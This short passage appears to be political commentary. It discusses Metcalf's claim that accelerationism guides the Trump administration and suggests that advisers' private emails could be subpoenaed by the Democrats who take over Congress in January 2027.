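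Metcalf thinks accelerationism guides the administration, but allows that Trump may be unaware of his own part in it. This is possible, since a president can carry out his advisers' ideas without knowing where they came from. The evidence therefore has to come from the advisers. Their emails and drafts are mostly private, but the Democrats who take over Congress in January 2027 will be able to subpoena some of them.
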